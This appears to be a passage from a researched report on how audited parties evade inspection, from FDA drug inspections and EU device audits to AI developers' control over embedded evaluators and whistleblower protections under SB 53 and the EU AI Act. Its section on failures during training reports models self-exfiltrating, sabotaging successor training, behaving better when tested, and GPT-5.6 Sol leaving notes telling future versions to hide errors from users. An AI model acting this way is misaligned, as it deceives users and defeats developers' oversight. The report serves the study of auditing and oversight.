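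Advance notice can also compromise the inspectors. In India, the companies that the FDA was about to inspect helped arrange its investigators' travel. Investigators described golf outings, trips to the Taj Mahal and hotel upgrades they never saw a bill for, according to the McGraw Center's *Americans Need Generic Drugs. But Can They Trust Them?* The FDA responded that it investigates any allegation of improper conduct.

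In 2014, the FDA began a pilot of unannounced and short-notice inspections in India. Newsweek (2019) reported that some staff in the FDA's India office had been leaking information to the industry, so the official running the pilot booked the investigators' travel through the US embassy. The McGraw Center article describes the results as "instantaneous". However, the FDA planned to give little or no notice of any inspection in India, so there were no announced inspections from the same period to compare with. The FDA halted the pilot in 2015.

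A second pilot was supposed to provide a proper test. According to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Takes A Scientific Look At Hot-Button Issue*, the FDA planned a statistically rigorous comparison of announced and unannounced inspections. The pilot began in India in March 2022 and in China in July 2023. NSF's *US FDA* (2025), a notice from a product-certification organisation, gives the numbers up to May 2024:

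| Country | Pilot inspections | Unannounced | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 114 | 94 | 20 |
| China | 28 | 16 | 12 |

The 32 other inspections are a small group to compare with the 110 unannounced ones, and inspectors may differ a lot in strictness. In June 2024, senior members of Congress told the FDA that they had found "tremendous variation in inspection outcomes" in its foreign programme, according to Pharma Manufacturing. In a group this small, a couple of strict inspectors could make surprise seem to have an effect when it has none, or hide a real effect. The FDA was still evaluating interim results in January 2025. In May 2025, it announced that it would expand unannounced inspections abroad, apparently without having published the comparison.

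A randomised trial of 23 public hospitals in Denmark found no benefit from surprise inspections (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017, *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*). Every hospital expected its inspection in the two days before a scheduled meeting with the inspectors. The inspectors came then at 11 hospitals, and about three months early at the other 12. They checked 113 indicators of quality and safety in the departments they visited, making more than 16,000 assessments in total. In both groups, hospitals fully met the standard in about 96% of assessments. The hospitals inspected early did 0.6 percentage points worse, a difference well within what chance could produce.

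This is good evidence that announced inspections can find ordinary lapses in quality. It is much weaker evidence that they can find deception. The organisers had agreed not to publish the results or let them affect accreditation, so the hospitals that knew the date had no formal reason to prepare, let alone hide anything. Ehlers and colleagues noted that an earlier Australian pilot study had suggested more organisations would fail if inspectors gave only short notice.

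Unannounced inspections also lose their surprise quickly. Those by the main American hospital accreditor last a week. AcademyHealth, a health research organisation, noted that employees know when the inspectors are there and that hospitals often train them for inspections. So inspectors get their most reliable evidence in the first few hours, before people have time to adjust.

### The European Union's surprise audits

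The European Union turned to surprise audits after the scandal over PIP's breast implants. Notified bodies could already visit manufacturers without warning, but a European Commission staff paper found that in most cases they had not, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Commercial pressure may be part of the explanation, since a notified body that made surprise visits risked losing clients to one that gave notice.

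The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 24 September 2013* (2013) tried to make unannounced audits standard. It called for one at least every three years, and more often for high-risk devices. At least two auditors should spend at least a day on site, at the manufacturer's expense, the trade publication MedTech Intelligence explained. The reform therefore took away the company's control over the date but left it paying the auditor. A separate regulation, adopted at the same time, clarified the criteria that notified bodies must meet, EUbusiness (2013) reported.

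By April 2014, more than 40 notified bodies had procedures for unannounced audits or were finalising them. But that June, the Commission admitted that it had no reliable information on how many such audits had taken place or what effect they had (WiredGov, *Restoring confidence in medical devices*, 2014). The gap was understandable, since the recommendation was only nine months old. The EU later made unannounced audits a legal requirement, but there still doesn't seem to be a good public evaluation of whether they catch more deception.

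### Choosing what the auditor sees

A surprise visit won't expose a false record that the company keeps up every day. PIP's design file would have listed the wrong gel whenever an auditor arrived. To catch such a record, the auditor has to compare it with something the company did not prepare.

Random sampling helps only if the auditor samples from the full set of results. Suppose a company has run 100 safety tests, of which five went badly, and the auditor has time to examine 20. If the company picks the 20, the auditor will see no bad results. If the auditor picks them at random from all 100, the chance of finding at least one bad result is about 68%. But if the company first removes the five from the list, the chance falls to zero, however well the auditor samples. The auditor could still truthfully report examining a random sample of 20 tests, which most readers would find reassuring.

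The auditor therefore needs a way to tell whether the list is complete. Outside records can help. For example, an auditor could have compared the amount of approved gel PIP bought with the number of implants it sold. The supplier's invoices would have been better evidence than PIP's copies, which PIP could have forged.

A company may also control how an auditor understands the evidence. GAO reported that FDA investigators abroad may rely on the factory they are inspecting to provide a translator. An investigator who asks the right question about a missing batch record might hear a softened version of the worker's answer. The FDA planned to pilot independent translators alongside its unannounced inspections, and GAO recommended that it use leading practices in designing both.

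Testing the product itself avoids some of these problems. "The FDA only conducts inspections, they don't test the drugs," a researcher named Ridley complained in *Professors Say the FDA Should Resume Rate of Inspections*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business. He noted that the US Department of Defense and some private health providers already used outside laboratories to choose suppliers. A laboratory that buys pills from an ordinary pharmacy does not need the factory's records or translator. Auditors can likewise take their own samples. Team-NB (2015), guidance from European notified bodies, covers product testing in connection with unannounced audits. Auditors still need to choose a realistic test, as the Volkswagen case showed.

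### Which parts of an audit can change?

Audits are still useful. A laboratory can find an impurity in a pill, but it can't read the factory's maintenance log or ask the night shift when the problem started. An auditor with access to confidential records can, and can often find the cause of a fault as well as its effects. Audits are also good at catching honest mistakes, because a company has no reason to hide a mistake it doesn't know about. The auditor may find one even on a visit arranged months ahead.

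Audits may also deter fraud. There is some evidence for this from Gujarat, where the worst polluters cut their pollution when auditors began to report more truthfully. They had good reason to, because the regulator was much more likely to punish extreme violations. It threatened to close the plant or ordered its electricity cut off in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where readings were less than 1.5 times the limit. Truthful audits would presumably deter very little if nobody acted on them.

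Someone other than the company can choose the auditor, set the fee and pay it from a common fund, even if companies must contribute to that fund. The auditor can choose the date and the samples, bring its own translator, and ask suppliers for their records. A second team can repeat some of the measurements without warning. The evidence is strongest for the combination tested in Gujarat and much weaker for unannounced visits alone.

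Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of their reform supported one another, so it is probably unwise to adopt only the cheapest. Without back-checks, auditors could pocket a higher fee without doing better work. Without random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still win business, even if somebody occasionally checked their results. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of doing the work. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the whole package cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, mainly from lower pollution, though they called these figures tentative.

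Assigning auditors at random is harder when they need a long time to understand what they are auditing. A chemist can measure an unfamiliar factory's wastewater on the first day, but a financial auditor may need months to learn a large company's books. For such cases, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. An AI developer's internal systems probably also take a long time to understand, so its auditors may need long appointments too. But the longer an auditor stays, the more important it is that the developer can't end the appointment over an unwelcome finding.

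## How much do AI developers control the audits they undergo?

Until the autumn of 2026, outsiders who tested a leading AI model usually saw it shortly before its release, for as long as the developer allowed. In October and November, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI announced that they had agreed to let evaluators work inside their companies, with access to internal records and staff. These embedded evaluators can see far more than earlier testers could. But the developers still chose them, and OpenAI in particular kept a lot of control over what they could look at and publish.

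### The usual test before release

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as its training progresses. In a typical outside test before launch, the developer gives evaluators access to a late checkpoint under a contract, and the evaluators try to find out what the model can do. OpenAI says it has supported such tests since GPT-4 and that the outside teams use their own methods. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that testers of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates.

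The freedom to choose methods is less useful to auditors who have little time to use them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had less time to test o3 and the related o4-mini than an earlier model, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. A model's score on a hacking test, for example, depends on how well the testers write their instructions and which tools they give the model, so a rushed test tends to make a model look less capable than it is. This helps a developer that wants to call its model safe, even if the developer did not intend it.

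Developers often have a say in the published text too. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement and that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary. METR approved the final wording and disclosed the arrangement, so readers could at least take it into account. The test examined only whether the model could speed up AI research, and METR warned that its summary did not assess whether the model followed its intended goals.

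Sometimes evaluators mainly review a document the developer wrote. In 2025, Anthropic argued in a risk report that the danger of sabotage by two of its Claude models was very low but not negligible. It gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR could check the reasoning, but for many claims it had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith. METR acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. For example, comparing the drafts would not reveal an experiment with unfavorable results if the company had left it out of both.

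Reviews can still influence what a company publishes. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that covers the danger of models automating AI research. It then published an updated review that reflected changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. METR also listed the differences between the two reviews, so outsiders can see how its opinion changed.

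METR has also tried to separate its assessments from product launches. It designed the exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) to be repeated periodically, regardless of what the participating companies were about to release. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, but they approved which non-public information it could disclose.

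Outsiders seldom see the contracts for assessments like these. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually write a separate contract for each assessment and can substantially influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication. So most of these assessments are developer-arranged audits, even if the evaluators are competent and take no money.

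### Failures that start during training

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argued in September 2026 that better tests of the finished model would not solve all of this. According to its paper, *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, such tests could not have caught failures like the one behind the July attack on Hugging Face, because those failures arose much earlier in development.

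Developers use their models internally, often long before release, so a model could do serious damage before outside testers get access to it. Apollo's examples include a model that sets up an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company, or that corrupts the training of its successor. Apollo also points out that safety depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where a model is running. An evaluator with access only to the model can't check those procedures. A model may also behave better than usual when it recognises a test.

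As a remedy, Apollo Research suggests that outsiders examine a model's training as well as the finished model. Its proposal, listed in *All Science Papers*, covers intermediate checkpoints, records of what the model did during training, the behaviour that training rewarded, and the developer's response to warning signs. OpenAI found, for example, that during training its GPT-5.6 Sol model had begun leaving instructions that advised future versions of itself to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An evaluator who received only the finished model might never have seen those instructions.

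Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was trying to become an embedded evaluator. The point about timing is still hard to dispute, since a test in September can't prevent an attack in July. But an embedded evaluator might not have prevented the attack either, since OpenAI's own researchers already had employee access and didn't prevent it.

More access also gives auditors more material to read, and a developer could hide a damaging record fairly well by handing it over along with many harmless ones. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days in total at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They had so much to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

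### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* described this access as broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with the METR team much as they would with a colleague, apart from customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak, because evaluators may also work for its competitors. According to Clubic, a French technology site, Anthropic says it will generally try to share these details, after internal approval, when an assessment depends on them.

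METR's right to publish is perhaps more important. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that it defined beforehand. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. So if Anthropic had an embarrassing page removed by labelling it "architecture", METR could at least tell readers that it disagreed.

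This seems to have taken some negotiation. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report, said both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

Anthropic gives other evaluators fewer rights than METR. It has three tiers, and METR is alone in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can still publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic may give it more access later. Starting cautiously with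 a new partner is sensible, but an evaluator hoping to move up a tier may be reluctant to upset the company that makes that decision.

Clubic reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and others consider METR too close to Anthropic, because Anthropic has ties to the AI safety movement from which METR came. Those ties aren't strong evidence of leniency, since people who worry about AI risk have a reason to look hard for it. METR's need for access is a more concrete problem. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies have provided access to models and credit for running them. A company might therefore not invite METR back after a harsh report.

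Accenture, a consulting firm, has much closer commercial ties to Anthropic. In September, Anthropic named the firm its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. The evaluators plan to simulate attacks, test safeguards and assess whether models behave as intended. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this first phase. The two companies have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, Tom's Guide noted. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

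A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture seems not to meet that standard, and its role is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own conditions for evaluators, which include financial independence from the company. Accenture could do excellent technical work and still hesitate to publish something that would hurt a business partner. Anthropic says the state or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such evaluations. This arrangement would resemble the central pool in the Gujarat experiment, but it would not help much if developers still chose the evaluators.

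### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a different job:

- Apollo will investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. It has also preliminarily agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring.
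- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the quality of OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation by models.
- Goodfire, which makes tools for analysing the inside of models, will help to monitor and debug training.

Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. It reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also compared Goodfire to a contractor and relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying it for over $5 billion. A company in this position can make models safer, but it is not well placed to tell the public that OpenAI has misled them.

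The table compares the other three agreements with those at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Access | Choice of questions | Funding | Duration | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams, with three exclusions | Apparently METR's | METR takes no payment | Under way by October 2026 | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can criticise |
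| Accenture at Anthropic | More limited than METR's | Agreed areas of testing | Anthropic pays | At an early stage in October 2026 | More limited rights than METR's |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, code and data; approved staff | Four agreed subjects | OpenAI supplies tools and computing | Four months | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
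| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from one training run | METR's, within that run | METR takes no payment | One training run at first | Publication after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and documents | An agreed subject, OpenAI's alignment tests | Unpaid; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | Six weeks from early December 2026 | No results on internal-only models; OpenAI may request other redactions |

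METR's two rows are the most useful to compare because the evaluator is the same. METR can apparently follow a lead from one part of Anthropic to another. At OpenAI it can set its own priorities, but only within the selected training run. If it found signs that a similar problem had begun in an earlier run, it would presumably have to ask for that run's records.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about such limits. Transluce can send only employees OpenAI approves, and OpenAI decides on any request for more access. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about it. That is a serious restriction, since the public would not otherwise hear about a dangerous internal model. The full findings will go to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the company's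 safety work. Transluce can also take disputes to the committee.

Transluce will, however, report what it asked to see, whether OpenAI agreed, and how any refusal affected its conclusions. Apollo negotiated similar rights, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Such reporting partly fixes an old weakness of audits. PIP's auditors had no idea what was missing, but if Transluce asks for the results of all 100 versions of a test and receives 80, the reader will learn that 20 are missing. The reporting helps only if the evaluator knows what to ask for.

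### What Apollo may repeat

Under its agreement, Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks in August. Apollo would first look for a gap in the monitoring records. If it found one, it could publish the finding without OpenAI's confirmation, although OpenAI might still request redactions. If Apollo had no access to those records, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declined, readers would learn that it had done so and how much this mattered, but probably not what the engineer said.

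There is a reasonable case for this rule. The engineer may have misremembered or may know only some of the facts, and an attestation gives readers more reliable evidence than a remark over lunch. It also commits the company, because OpenAI could violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements if it knowingly attested to something false about a catastrophic risk.

But the rule works worst where deception is most likely, because a company that has hidden something will not want to attest to it, and facts that only an insider knows are the hardest for Apollo to establish without that attestation. A refusal is some evidence of a problem, but OpenAI could also refuse when the engineer is wrong.

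OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest people. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This would probably discourage an employee who wanted to report a manager. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that there is a process for obtaining company statements about things they learn informally.

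### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Many AI safety researchers said that the November agreements did not provide it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Internal messages mattered in the Boeing case, where they showed that employees had raised concerns about MCAS.

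Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. He had been the technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, so he knew the subject well, but he also had a personal dispute with the company. Mother Jones pointed to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

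OpenAI describes the agreements as a beginning. A spokesperson told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that OpenAI expects "to deepen these relationships over time". Lama Ahmad, who leads this work, said the company was giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims. OpenAI also says assessors will get some of the same internal resources as its researchers, including source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

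The critics seem to be right about the current terms. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the limits. It is less clear whether OpenAI is abandoning the pledge or working toward it slowly. Transluce and OpenAI plan to do a more complete assessment after the pilot, in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but he was worried that OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's pledge.

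Even full access might not change much on its own. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if developers give their findings little weight in decisions. Apollo wants evaluators to verify or falsify specific safety claims and report publicly on the results. This would make it easier to catch a false claim, though a developer that helps choose the claims could leave out the one it is worried about.

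### How deep would an audit have to go?

Readers of an audit report need to know how much deception the auditors could have missed. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less for granted and examine the whole organisation. Only the top level is meant to rule out material deception, so the last column is partly inferred for the other three.

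| Level | What the auditors do | Is it possible now? | What it could reveal about deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess a system, largely with the company's information | Yes, it matches the best current practice | False claims that the auditors' own tests contradict |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers | Conflicts between public claims, internal records and what staff say |
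| AAL-3 | Check more of the assumptions that lower levels accept | Not yet | Probably some well-organised concealment, but not all of it |
| AAL-4 | Examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet | Enough to rule out material deception |

A developer that removed three bad test runs from its records would have a good chance of getting past an AAL-1 audit. At AAL-2, an auditor might notice that the company had used more computing power for testing than the remaining runs required, or might hear about the missing runs from an engineer. An AAL-4 auditor would need to know that the records were complete. Brundage and colleagues say that this is not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and they call for research and early trials.

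METR's position at Anthropic appears closest to AAL-2, because METR can compare documents with internal systems and conversations. Transluce's pilot looks more like AAL-1 with some extra access. These are rough judgements, and either evaluator might do better or worse in practice. Even so, these levels suggest that a favourable report from either would not rule out deliberate deception.

Access alone won't make an auditor independent. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They recommend waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry, and urge research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Under their proposal, a separate body would audit the auditors and could take away their accreditation.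 Several of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which stand to gain from more auditing, though stricter rules would apply to them too.

Because developers keep changing their models, Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and to withdraw the findings automatically when those conditions change. This would at least make it harder for a developer to use an old audit to advertise a system that has since changed.

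### What the law requires

Developers undergo most audits voluntarily. In late September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord, pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). But the developers have chosen the evaluators themselves, and Anthropic pays one of them. OpenAI says that its four agreements support its commitments under the Accord, so a company can apparently claim to honour the Accord while deciding whom the evaluators meet.

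Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring audits, although the duty does not begin immediately. Once it does, a developer cannot simply cancel its audits when they become inconvenient. Whether the audits uncover deception will depend on who chooses and pays the auditor, as it did in Gujarat, and on whether the auditor can inspect records unannounced.

California removed the audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it, but legislators have proposed other ways to organise audits. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection against lawsuits. This is quite close to Europe's system for medical devices, and developers could likewise shop for a lenient certifier. The legal protection would also make deceiving a certifier more harmful, because the developer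 could use the certificate to defend itself against lawsuits from people it had harmed.

AB 1405, another Californian bill from 2025, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out certain audits of AI systems, and would let people report auditors' misconduct. This could discourage auditors from signing off work they had not done. It would not by itself stop a developer from choosing a lenient auditor, or help an honest auditor find records that the developer had hidden.

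The European Union relies partly on a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter commit to having independent external evaluators test their most advanced models, in addition to running their own tests. They are exempt in some cases, for instance if a model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for qualified evaluators but find none. The developer normally appoints the evaluators and arranges their access, so it knows when they will test the model. It also knows when the European Commission will evaluate a model itself.

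Neither the code nor the Accord gives evaluators a clear right to arrive unannounced. METR may have come closest to surprise access at Anthropic, because an evaluator who already has a desk and a login can presumably open records that nobody has prepared. That access depends on an agreement with Anthropic, which no law obliges the company to renew.

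## What may insiders report under California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act?

Employees of an AI developer often already have the access that outside evaluators must negotiate for. An engineer can read internal messages or ask a colleague what happened to a test without anyone thinking of it as an audit. Telling someone outside the company what she learned is harder, because her contract probably forbids it and her employer can fire her.

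In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. They also complained that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because those laws protect people who report violations and the risks they feared were not yet illegal (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). California has since protected some employees who report dangers that break no law. The European Union protects a much wider group of people, but only if they report a suspected breach of its rules.

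### California's two tiers

SB 53 builds on an older law, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. That law bars employers in every industry from punishing an employee for reporting a suspected violation of law to a government agency, or to someone in the company who can investigate it. SB 53 gave AI developers new duties, so their employees now have more violations to report. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, lists several, including a misleading statement about safety, an incident the developer failed to report, and a failure to follow its own safety framework. Any employee, whether a receptionist or the head of safety, may report the company if she has good reason to believe it lied about a catastrophic risk.

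SB 53 also protects reports of dangers that break no law, but only if they come from covered employees, defined as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety ...". For example, a developer might publish honest test results showing that its model can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, then release the model with weak safeguards. This may be legal, since SB 53 does not prescribe a level of care. A member of the safety team who reported the danger to the state's attorney general would be protected from retaliation, but a colleague in sales who made the same report would have no protection under either law.

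SB 53 doesn't make clear who counts as a covered employee. LawAI suggests that everyone working on information security might qualify, because one kind of critical safety incident is unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to a loss of property. On a narrow reading, only the safety staff who work on catastrophic risks would qualify. The courts may eventually settle this, but until then some employees can't be sure whether they are covered.

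The danger must also meet SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. LawAI points out that a risk of hundreds of deaths at different times and places might not be enough. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so a model that helps a criminal shut down a hospital's network would probably not qualify, however many patients were in danger. The whistleblower sections refer to "foundation models" in general, so they seem to cover dangers from models trained with less than 10^26 operations as well as from larger ones.

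### Reporting in California

Under SB 53, a covered employee may report a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. LawAI warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. The list also omits the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports. Employees can still report violations of law to that office under section 1102.5, because it is a government agency. Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 expressly protects someone who goes to a newspaper, even in an emergency.

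Large developers must also provide an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses of wrongdoing. This makes it harder for a middle manager to bury a complaint. However, SB 53 does not explicitly stop a company from trying to identify the author. If fifteen people can use the channel and only two of them attended the meeting that a report describes, the company can soon work out who wrote it.

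LawAI seems a little too pessimistic in criticising the external channels for having no confidentiality requirements. SB 53 lets covered employees use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of an early draft, explains that officials must keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review. It is less clear whether the caller's name stays confidential after that. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests.

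SB 53 protects employees from retaliation if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that there is a violation or a sufficiently serious danger, even if they turn out to be wrong. A covered employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the internal channel, but this lower standard could mislead her. LawAI notes that she could properly use the channel to report a sincere but weak suspicion, and then have no claim under SB 53's ban on retaliation if the company identified and punished her.

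A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She must show that her report, more likely than not, contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons even if she had not made the report. Shifting the burden of proof matters because a company can usually find some other complaint about an employee, such as a missed deadline. While the case continues, she can ask a judge to halt the retaliation, and the judge must consider whether refusing would deter her colleagues from reporting. An appeal does not suspend such an order. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

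The financial penalty for retaliation is small. An employer is liable to each affected employee for up to $10,000 per violation, according to the text of section 1102.5 on FindLaw, a legal reference site. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about eleven minutes. SB 53's larger penalty, up to $1 million per violation, is for false statements, missing documents, unreported incidents and a developer's failure to follow its own framework, not for retaliation.

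A lawsuit could cost the company much more, though there is some disagreement about how much. LawAI expects a whistleblower who wins to be entitled to damages. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that SB 53 does not specify damages or back pay. She also notes that it permits arbitration agreements, which move disputes from the courts to private hearings. Other Californian laws may fill some of these gaps, since SB 53 lets employees combine its remedies with others. Employees would presumably want to know which remedies they have before making a report.

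Section 1102.5 also does not stop an employer from acting against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secrets, a weakness that could matter a lot in AI. A developer might argue that unpublished test results are trade secrets and that it may therefore punish the data engineer who sent them to the state. SB 53's own protection contains no such exception, so the employees it covers may be safer than others who report the same violation.

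### The European Union's broader group

Article 87 of the AI Act, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies Directive (EU) 2019/1937, the Whistleblower Directive, to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them. EU directives work through national laws, so a whistleblower in Dublin would normally rely on Ireland's version. Koivula and Koch, in their guide to the Directive for people working in AI, say that every member state had adopted such a law by July 2025. However, the European Commission found in 2024 that several of these laws needed improvement, including in their protection against retaliation.

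The Directive protects people who learned of a breach through their work. They include employees, self-employed people, subcontractors, suppliers, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, job applicants and people who have left the company. It also protects individuals who help with a report, and colleagues or relatives who might face retaliation for it. LawAI criticises SB 53 for leaving out relatives, who often work in the same industry in the San Francisco area. But section 1102.5 forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee for being related to someone who reported a violation of law. The gap therefore mainly affects relatives of people who report dangers that break no law.

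A person can report a suspected breach of the AI Act, or an attempt to defeat its purpose while obeying its wording. Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee reporting that one of the most advanced models has inadequate cybersecurity, which would breach Article 55. The Directive does not protect a report of a danger that breaches no rule. This gap probably matters less than it would in California, because a provider of one of the most advanced models will often breach Article 55 if it neglects a serious danger. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the protection covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model.

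The Directive is also more favourable to whistleblowers on trade secrets, which they may disclose if doing so is necessary to expose a breach and serves the public interest. They may not disclose confidential communications between lawyers and clients, and the Directive excludes certain national security matters.

Whistleblowers can report to their company, to a public authority, or to both at once. Organisations with 50 or more employees must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Unlike California, the EU also protects people who go public, if one of these conditions holds:

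- They have already reported the breach internally or to an authority, and nobody has taken appropriate action in time, which normally means within three months.
- They reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger, for example of physical harm or irreversible damage.
- They have reasonable grounds to expect retaliation if they report to an authority, or to suspect that the authority is colluding with the company.

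Countries have implemented this part differently, often allowing people to go public only as a last resort. An employee who wants to call a journalist should check the national law first.

The EU's standard of belief is close to California's. A whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true when she reported it and that it revealed a breach. She keeps her protection even if investigators later find no violation. If she suffers retaliation, her employer must show that its decision had nothing to do with the report. She can get her job back with full back pay, and some countries add damages.

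### The AI Office's tool

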